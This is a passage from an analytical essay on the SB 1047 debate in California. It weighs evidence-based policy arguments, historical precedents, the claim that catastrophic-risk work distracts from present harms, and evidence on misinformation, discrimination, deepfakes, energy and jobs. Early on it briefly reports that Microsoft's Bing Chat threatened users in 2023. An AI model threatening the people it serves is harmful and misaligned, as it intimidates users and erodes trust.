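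In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew on the same history to argue that legislators who demand too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. In their view, the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers.

Part of the reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The episode was harmless, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong, so other researchers could learn little from it. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can spot a language model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the subtler associations it makes between groups and traits are much harder to find. Dangers without precedent leave no record until they occur. The space shuttle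 *Challenger*, which Price also discussed, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

The authors were also suspicious of who does the research. They cited a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which concern for technical performance far outweighed concern for users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. The authors criticized a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" because five of its 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Li was one of the five, and the article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California Report.

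These arguments apply to present harms as well as catastrophic ones. Casper and colleagues quoted Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Lofgren thought the evidence was ample. If critics demand strong evidence before California regulates bioweapons risks, industry lobbyists may make the same demand about hiring software.

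The authors then described a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries had used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted doubt about the science and then cited the doubt as a reason to wait. To show how similar the arguments were, the authors printed unattributed statements from the tobacco and climate debates beside an unattributed extract from a letter by Lofgren and her colleagues, and invited readers to guess which was which.

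The exercise is clever but proves little. People who rightly resist a false alarm also say that the evidence is too weak, so similar wording can't show who is right. The paper also treated Newsom unfairly. It counted him among those who opposed the bill because the risks it addressed had not been observed, and it quoted his calls for science but left out his statement that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

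They accepted, however, that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do. They objected mainly to postponing rules that would produce information. On this point they were close to Bommasani and colleagues, who also wanted policies that generate evidence.

### How well the precedents fit

The comparison with tobacco has a weakness, because by the mid-1960s researchers had documented decades of deaths from smoking, while in 2024 there was no such record of mass casualties from AI. One statement that Casper and colleagues reprinted came from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer the year before, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed.

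| | Tobacco in the mid-1960s | Fossil fuels around 1980 | Frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Many deaths, which studies had linked to smoking | Rising carbon dioxide, with most of the damage still ahead | No mass casualties, but documented present harms such as deepfakes |
| What companies knew privately | Their own research confirmed the harm | Their own models predicted warming | Their own tests showed some of what models could do |
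| What companies said publicly | They stressed uncertainty | They stressed uncertainty | Several warned of catastrophe, though some of these opposed SB 1047 |

Fossil fuels are a better precedent, because the most important early evidence was a prediction. Scientists could measure carbon dioxide as it accumulated and calculate the warming it would cause, long before most of the damage. Repeated tests of AI models could play a similar role by tracking rising capabilities. But predicting harm from those tests would involve uncertainties that the climate scientists did not face. Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever anyone intends, while a capable model contributes to a massacre only if someone chooses to use it that way, obtains the materials and succeeds, or if the model itself acts dangerously.

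Another difference is that tobacco and oil companies denied dangers they knew about, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of dangers that had not yet materialized. Some commenters on the draft of the California Report argued that AI companies were more cooperative than the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had been. Neither the California Report nor Casper and colleagues showed that an AI company had hidden evidence that its models could cause a catastrophe.

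AI does resemble the precedents in that the companies know far more than anyone else. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index that scored major AI developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing their measures to reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models once people were using them. When so little is disclosed, an outsider who finds no evidence of danger has not learned much. The precedents therefore give lawmakers a good reason to ask developers for information and to be wary when a company that holds the data says there is too little of it.

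The historical cases don't show how likely a catastrophe is, partly because of how the authors chose them. Some commenters told the California group that its cases described policy successes and left out policy failures. None of the cases is about a government that regulated early against a danger that turned out to be small. People remember tobacco and climate change because the warnings were right. Judging how much weight a warning deserves would also require counting the warnings that proved wrong, which neither group of authors did.

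### Rules that outlive their assumptions

A law that comes too early can also do lasting damage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates for a new technology risk "freezing early assumptions into law", which limits experimentation and learning. Companies may respond by moving elsewhere or by designing around the rules in ways that preserve the risk.

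Legal scholars call the hardening of law "ossification". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats it as a particular problem for laws written as rules rather than standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date when the facts change. A court can apply a standard to a situation the legislature never imagined.

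SB 1047 covered models above a threshold of computing power and cost, on the assumption that the most dangerous models would be those that took the most computing power to train. That assumption began to look doubtful within months of the veto. As Bommasani and colleagues described, developers were getting large improvements by letting models use more computing power while answering a question, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a strong model could need much less training than before. This lends some support to Newsom's warning about smaller models, although a cheap model that performs well is not necessarily dangerous.

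An outdated threshold would mostly have made the law miss models it should have covered. That would have been a failure, but it would not have forced anyone to follow a bad safety practice. The state could also have updated the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues thought a computing threshold might work best as an easy first filter to find developers to examine more closely, which is roughly how the bill used it. Developers' main duty was to take reasonable care, a standard that would have become more demanding without an amendment as the industry learned better methods.

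The concern is more serious for detailed technical requirements. Bommasani and colleagues cited building codes, such as California's 7.5-inch limit on the height of a stair, to show that strict rules and a thriving industry can coexist. They also noted that the codes reached this balance through "significant trial and error". Builders had made many staircases before that limit was set. In 2024, AI developers had no comparable experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, which supports Anthropic's objection to letting the state prescribe the tests.

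Legislatures can update laws after passing them. California has amended its data-breach notification law several times as new threats appeared. Ossification is also a risk of waiting. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that it can prevent legislatures from making law in the first place, so a good law proposed later may be just as hard to pass as a bad early law would be to repeal.

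## Whether attention to catastrophic risk takes away from present harms

The DAIR reply and EFF's letter both claimed, without offering evidence, that attention to catastrophic risk takes away from present harms. Lessig's advice to pass the wildfire bill first and a flood bill later works only if that claim is false.

People who say that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms may mean several things:

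- The public worries less about discrimination or deepfakes after hearing about catastrophes. Researchers can test this with experiments.
- Donors and researchers move their money and time from present harms to catastrophic ones. Checking this takes records of grants and research over several years.
- Legislators who work on a bill like SB 1047 have less time and political capital for other AI bills. Checking this takes a legislative record and some idea of what would have happened without the bill.

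Attention can mean public concern or legislative time, among other things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Voters could stay just as worried about biased hiring software even if their legislature spent the whole session on bioweapons.

### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

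One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance they gave the outcome of occurring within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two in the second study because they realized that answers to the capability question might mix likelihood with impact.

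The table gives the main effects of reading the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

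An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The correction matters because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total, and with that many tests some effects will look real by chance.

The headlines shifted people's views of existential risk in the expected direction. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but five of the six changes were positive. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in Study 3, which used the same question and more people. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

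Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the body of their paper than in its title, writing that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which leaves room for a small effect. A rough calculation from the p-value in Study 3 suggests that the true effect on perceived impact could range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4.

The design has other limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the critics were worried about months of news coverage. The distraction hypothesis is about scarce attention, but participants rated each risk separately and could rate them all as serious without choosing between them. The headlines were also about existential risk, while SB 1047 was mostly about people misusing models for attacks far short of extinction.

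Even so, these experiments are much better evidence than either side had in 2024. They make it unlikely that reading a frightening article about superintelligence stops people from caring about deepfakes.

### What moves people to act

Concern does not always lead to action, so people may give less time to a cause they still care about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in the headline experiments.

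Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This study is about mobilization, so it cannot show whether hearing about one danger weakens people's response to another. But if warnings of extinction move so few people to act, they are probably not drawing many activists away from campaigns about jobs, which is one version of the worry. Messages about weapons, the theme closest to SB 1047, moved people more than those about extinction but less than those about jobs or children.

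The results have some weaknesses. Respondents reported what would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message could lower a theme's result, as happened with mental health. Focus groups also suggested that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect that worry with politics and often see retraining as their own responsibility. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risks, including catastrophic ones.

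Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over present harms, such as suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, could produce rules on testing, audits and liability that also help against catastrophes. They hope for this outcome but admit that it isn't automatic and that such campaigns might achieve only age limits for chatbots. If they are right, people worried mainly about pathogens have their own reason to support laws on present harms.

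### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the distraction argument out as premises and a conclusion. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
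3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to focus legislation on AI systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms if it has these effects. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the paper examined whether each effect was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

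They agreed that investment had soared, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the investment and the increased worry about existential risk. Technology executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but they attributed this to the money and power the executives already had, and noted that executives in the tobacco and energy industries had usually played risks down. They found little sign of the third effect, companies changing the subject from present harms. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

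For the fourth effect they used California as a counterexample, since Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the distraction argument is about how legislators spent the months before the governor made his decision. If SB 1047 used up time that legislators needed for another bill, the veto made things worse, because California then got neither.

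The authors also rejected the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. They granted that some trade-offs could exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which fairly describes the evidence. But they tested only the four effects they had listed, and a critic could name others, such as young researchers choosing better-paid work on catastrophic risk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that DAIR attacked in its reply. His affiliation matters less than it would for a survey because readers can check each step of the argument.

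### Money and research effort

Swoboda and colleagues relied heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald for data on funding and attention. The analysis compared search interest and funding before and after existential risk became front-page news that spring, following the pause letter and a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading researchers and executives. Interest in AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and organizations working on them were still receiving grants.

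Some grants for work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

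A simple statistical model of the search data gave mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise and searches about copyright tended to fall. Both effects were modest. The model assumed that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that donors abandon present harms as soon as extinction risk becomes a popular cause. They show little beyond that. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so money given in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before that spring, and the figures end that year. Grants to a few advocacy groups also reveal little about what researchers at universities and companies choose to work on.

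It is also hard to decide what would count as a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funding for work on present harms grows from $50 million to $80 million while funding for work on catastrophic risk grows from $50 million to $320 million. Work on present harms has gained $30 million, which a supporter could call growth, but its share of the total has fallen from half to a fifth, which a critic could call distraction. Neither would know how much donors would have given to work on present harms if nobody had mentioned catastrophes.

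People who disagree about the size of the catastrophic risk from AI will disagree about whether spending on it is a distraction, even if it is proven that the money came from work on present harms. Some money should go towards preventing an AI-assisted pandemic if that is a realistic danger, but all of it is wasted if the danger is negligible.

### The bills California passed in 2024

The form of this argument most relevant to SB 1047 is that work on catastrophic risk takes legislative time away from present harms. In his August 2024 reply to Lofgren, Wiener listed nine other AI bills that were then pending. Newsom signed five of them, according to a list his office published on the day he vetoed SB 1047.

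| Bill | Subject | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1836 | Digital replicas of dead people | Signed |
| AB 1856 | Sexual deepfakes | Not on the list, but Newsom signed SB 926 on the same subject |
| AB 2355 | Disclosure in AI-generated political ads | Signed |
| AB 2655 | Platforms to remove or label deceptive election content | Signed |
| AB 2839 | Deceptive AI-altered election material | Signed |
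| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Failed in the Senate |
| AB 3211 | Disclosure of synthetic content | Not on the list, but SB 942 covers similar ground |
| SB 933 | AI-generated child sexual abuse images | Not on the list, but Newsom signed AB 1831 and SB 1381 on the same subject |
| SB 942 | Marking and detecting AI-generated content | Signed |

Legislators often introduce overlapping bills, so the absence of the three bills from the list does not mean that California neglected their subjects. Discrimination is different, because no other bill on the list replaced AB 2930.

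Not all of the signed laws lasted. A federal judge blocked most of AB 2839 on free-speech grounds within weeks of its signing, and in August 2025 he struck down both that law and AB 2655.

Newsom's office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, but its own list has 18. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also gives 18. Four of the bills deal with sexual deepfakes or AI-generated images of child abuse, three with elections, and two with digital replicas of people's voices or likenesses. Others cover health care, schools, privacy and the disclosure of training data.

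Of the harms Lofgren had listed, the 18 laws cover misinformation and deepfakes well. None of them is a general rule against discrimination. The closest is SB 1120, which stops health insurers from letting software replace a doctor's judgment about care. None addresses environmental effects. Workers get limited protection from a law that keeps performers from signing away digital copies of themselves in vaguely worded contracts.

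One of the 18, SB 896, requires the state's emergency services office to analyze how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. Newsom told the office to study water systems over the following year and communications after that. He evidently saw no conflict in signing SB 896 together with the bills on deepfakes.

### Who opposed AB 2930

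AB 2930 is the best candidate for a bill that SB 1047 might have crowded out. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 1047, and it dealt with the kind of hiring tool that Wiener's bill left out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes how the version of 24 June would have worked:

- Companies that made or used automated tools for important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or loans, would have to assess each tool for discrimination before its first use and every year afterwards.
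- If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the company could not sell or use the tool until it had reduced the risk.
- People would learn that a tool was helping to decide about them, and could ask for an explanation and correct wrong data.
- If the tool alone made the decision, they could ask for another process where this was technically feasible.
- Public prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination.

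AB 2930's duties resemble those in SB 1047, with testing before release and a ban on release while an unreasonable risk remains. But AB 2930 would have reached far more companies than SB 1047, which covered a handful of developers at most. It applied to banks, hospitals, landlords and employers, but exempted firms with fewer than 55 employees whose tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

Opponents of Bauer-Kahan's bill included Google, Verizon, the hospital chain Kaiser Permanente and associations of bankers, insurers, doctors and mortgage lenders. Health care, finance and insurance groups each asked for an exemption, saying other laws already regulated them. Google argued that what is illegal without AI is already illegal with it, and that the bill would create one standard for human decision-makers and another for software. Bauer-Kahan partly addressed this objection by limiting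 the bill to discrimination that was already unlawful. Two civil-liberties groups, EFF and ACLU California Action, also opposed the bill.

Consumer Reports, Legal Aid at Work and TechEquity supported it, as did Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors of SB 1047. That sponsor's support for both bills suggests that it did not see them as competing, although an organization with limited staff might have neglected one for the other.

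The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14. Senators then narrowed the bill to employment decisions, but it still failed. CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) records that it went to the inactive file on 31 August at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that this happened about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned.

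### After the veto

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered employment, finance and housing. CalMatters (2025) reported that its opponents included large technology companies, venture capital firms, Kaiser Permanente and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. Hospitals and the health software company Epic Systems objected to the cost and to a requirement for outside audits by 2030. Bauer-Kahan held the bill back just before the legislature adjourned, and Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed this partly to the technology industry's concerns. About two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on frontier models (Governor of California, 2025).

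California acted on some other present harms in 2025, but not all. Newsom signed SB 243, which addressed a new harm that had caused public alarm. It requires companies offering companion chatbots (AI systems that people talk to as friends or partners) to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. But he vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying only on software when they discipline or fire someone. California failed twice that year to regulate automated decisions that affect many employers.

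Some people expected the defeat of SB 1047 to bring the two causes closer together. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, Dean Ball quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who asked whether people worried about existential risk should join with unions, actors and ethics groups to back one large AI bill. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, disliked the idea because he feared it would lead to paperwork for every new use of AI, but he thought it might work given how the public felt about AI. If he was right, the campaign for SB 1047 could have gained supporters for laws on present harms.

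At least one prominent critic has changed his mind. Arvind Narayanan, whose phishing example EFF had borrowed, responded to the headline experiments by publicly admitting he had been wrong about the distraction argument, which he had dropped more than a year earlier. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's influence on policy, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

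### Did SB 1047 crowd out other laws?

The claim that SB 1047 crowded out AB 2930 implies that AB 2930 would have passed without it. Nobody can observe the 2024 session without SB 1047, and the 18 signatures don't settle the matter, since there might otherwise have been 20. But Bauer-Kahan introduced similar bills in three successive years, and Wiener's efforts were at a different stage in each, so the years can be compared.

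| Year | Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions | Wiener's bill on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee | Only an outline, SB 294, published in September |
| 2024 | AB 2930 passed the Assembly but failed in the Senate | SB 1047 passed both houses, and Newsom vetoed it |
| 2025 | AB 1018 stalled on the eve of adjournment | SB 53 became law |

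The 2023 bill on automated decisions failed before SB 1047 existed. The bill got further in 2024, when SB 1047 was taking up the most attention. If SB 1047 had been the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite.

The timing in 2024 also suggests that SB 1047 did not crowd out AB 2930 on the Senate floor. The Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval on 29 August, two days before AB 2930 went to the inactive file, so the bills were not competing for time at the end of the session. Bauer-Kahan's own time is a more likely constraint, because she was steering AB 2930 while her committee dealt with Wiener's bill. But Newsom signed three of her other AI bills in September, so she still had time for other legislation.

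AB 2930 also faced enough opposition to explain its failure. Insurers and mortgage lenders had little at stake in SB 1047 and would have fought a costly new duty in any year. A bill that burdens thousands of businesses is harder to pass than one that punishes people who make sexual deepfakes, because those people have no trade association to defend them. That difference is a much better explanation than SB 1047 for which bills on present harms succeeded.

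Evidence from other states is mixed. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, with many of the same provisions as AB 2930. Someone who believes that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms could cite the fact that Colorado's legislators were not also considering SB 1047. But Connecticut's legislators were not considering it either, and a veto threat stopped a comprehensive AI bill there the same year.

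Three attempts by one legislator are a small sample, and the bills differed in scope and in how far they got. AB 2930 may still have lost a few votes, or some of its supporters' effort, to SB 1047. But the record makes it unlikely that SB 1047 blocked laws on present harms in general, and is only weak evidence that it blocked AB 2930. A critic would need more direct evidence, such as a senator who gave up AB 2930 in exchange for votes on SB 1047.

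## How well documented the present harms were

Lofgren had called five present harms "demonstrable", from misinformation to workforce displacement. The evidence was stronger for some than for others, and in August 2024 one of the five was still mostly a prediction. Other critics repeated parts of her list, usually as if the evidence for each item were equally good.

### Observed, measured and forecast harm

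An observed harm is one with documented cases, such as that of a girl whose classmates made a fake nude image of her. A measured harm is one whose extent has been estimated from a survey, a count or records covering many people. A forecast harm is one that has been predicted, however well founded the prediction. Victims can come forward long before anyone measures a harm, and researchers can measure one part of a harm while only forecasting another.

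The question of marginal risk applies to present harms too, so the table also notes where AI's own contribution was unclear.

| Harm | August 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Observed, with little sign that AI made it worse | Counts from the 2024 elections found few AI fakes and no clear effect on results |
| Discrimination | Observed, and measured in a few systems in use | Measured in many tests of language models, but rarely in employers' real decisions |
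| Nonconsensual deepfakes | Observed, with rough survey estimates | Observed, with large counts of tools and images but no good count of victims |
| Environmental impacts | Electricity use of all data centres estimated, AI's share uncertain, growth forecast | Much the same, with better estimates |
| Workforce displacement | Mostly forecast | Weaker employment of young workers in exposed jobs measured, cause disputed |

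In 2024, "demonstrable" described deepfakes and discrimination well but workforce displacement poorly. Deepfakes would also have been a better example of a harm with "ample evidence" than misinformation, which Lofgren chose in her letter.

### Misinformation

People had used AI to deceive voters by August 2024. Before that year's New Hampshire primary, voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. But it was unclear whether AI made such deception more effective. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment by political scientist Christopher Lucas and two colleagues. Deepfake videos convinced over 40 percent of a representative sample of Americans of scandals that had never happened, but text headlines and audio recordings with equivalent false stories worked just as well.

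Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reported that, six weeks before the presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would spread misleading information. It called this alarm premature and found very little evidence to support it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, including one in which a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

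Even if a single fake is cheap to make, AI could still matter by letting someone make thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the difficulty had always been getting people to see and believe lies, not producing them, and that most people who believe political falsehoods already want to. They were assessing their own forecast, having predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and they acknowledged that WIRED's list might be missing many cases. Kapoor was also first author on the open-models paper that Lofgren cited in her letter.

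Other counts also found that AI played a small part in the 2024 elections. The News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 falsehoods about the US presidential election and linked only 6 percent to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of viral AI content during that summer's European elections and no evidence that AI disinformation had affected the results, according to Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good*. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the Dartmouth social scientist Herbert Chang suggested that AI's impact seemed muted because traditional formats still worked better.

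These counts cover only the fakes that somebody noticed, made with the tools of 2024. Conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive than a fake picture. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots' persuasiveness on about 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This was an experiment, and no election study has yet found a comparable effect on votes.

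*Don't Panic Yet*, a longer review from the Knight Institute, warns that the focus on AI misuse in elections can divert attention from other harms. This is the same distraction hypothesis, applied to election misuse, which is on Lofgren's own list of harms.

### Discrimination

The best evidence in 2024 came from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted costs to estimate how sick they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The study was strong evidence of harm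 because it measured bias in a system that was affecting real patients, although the software had nothing to do with chatbots.

The evidence on hiring was thinner, and most of it came from tests. Researchers usually take a résumé, change only the name so that it suggests a different race or sex, and compare the results. Wilson and Caliskan did this with more than 500 résumés for *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). The models they tested significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons and names associated with women in only 11 percent.

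Larger audits have since found a more complicated pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models released over three years, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each. The audit was modelled on well-known field experiments in which economists sent fictitious applications to human employers. In newer models, the bias changed direction rather than simply shrinking. Models that favoured names associated with white people also tended to favour men's names.

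The wording of the job advertisement can matter as much as the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some marked them down when it emphasized cultural fit. An employer that updates its software or rewrites an advertisement could therefore reverse which candidates lose out without knowing it.

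These hiring audits show how models treat invented applicants, not how many real people were denied a job. An employer may use different software or have a recruiter check its choices. A biased model may also discriminate less than the recruiter it replaces. Discrimination by AI was well documented in 2024 and still is, but no one has measured its total extent in hiring.

These audits are laboratory tests of what a model does, so anyone who accepts them as evidence of a present harm cannot consistently reject tests of dangerous capabilities just because those are also done in a laboratory. The remaining difference is that employers use hiring software every day, whereas very few people try to build a weapon.

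### Nonconsensual deepfakes

The harm sexual deepfakes did to people was well documented in 2024. That February, fake nude images of 16 eighth-graders circulated at a California middle school. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cited news reports that people had used apps such as Telegram to make fake nudes of more than 680,000 women. A week after Lofgren's letter, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that "undress" people in photographs, alleging that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

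How many people had suffered this was much less clear. *Behind the Deepfake* pointed to an earlier survey by Flynn and colleagues (2022) as one of the few available. In it, 14.1 percent of respondents reported at least one form of abuse:

- 11.3 percent said someone had created an altered image of them without consent.
- 10.4 percent said someone had distributed one.
- 10.1 percent said someone had threatened to.

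These figures include images altered with ordinary editing software, so they overstate AI's role. The broad definition may also help explain why men in the survey reported more abuse than women, even though other evidence strongly indicates that women are more often the victims of sexual deepfakes.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many of the models appeared to be intended for making sexual images, although the hosting sites' terms prohibited this.

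In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The group extrapolated from a sample, and not every image showed a real person who had objected.

Counts of downloads and images don't measure how many people were harmed or how badly, because one downloader can make hundreds of pictures of the same woman, and a single picture can circulate for years. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that much of the research on such abuse deals with people who share intimate images rather than those who fabricate them. The 2025 international review chaired by Bengio called for longer studies of how deepfakes affect people. It cited a survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target,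 though such fear is only part of the harm.

These gaps affect estimates of how common the abuse is, but they don't cast doubt on whether it happens or whether AI contributes to it. Of the five harms, AI most obviously made this one worse. The paper Lofgren cited had already found considerable marginal risk from open models for this kind of abuse.

### Environmental impacts

Lofgren did not specify which environmental impacts she meant, but electricity use is the easiest to measure. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies had together used about 460 terawatt-hours in 2022. Its projection for 2026 ranged from 620 to 1,050 terawatt-hours because growth was so uncertain.

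In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency estimated that data centres alone used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the increase. The estimate for 2022 was higher, but it also included cryptocurrencies, so the two figures do not show that consumption fell.

The 2024 figure for data centres' electricity use is a measurement, or close to one, while the 2030 figure is a forecast. Neither measures harm. Only part of the consumption is due to AI, since data centres also store photographs and stream films, and the damage depends on whether the power comes from coal or wind and on how much local water a site uses. The evidence on deepfakes is almost the reverse, because the victims are easy to identify but the total is hard to establish. "Demonstrable" was a fair word for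 the electricity use in 2024, but much of the concern was about future growth.

### Workforce displacement

Economists had very little evidence in August 2024 that AI was putting people out of work on a large scale. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, the earliest figure in a Census Bureau survey. Recent graduates' job prospects had been worsening relative to other workers' for years before that. Some illustrators and translators had already lost work to AI, but displacement across the workforce was still a forecast.

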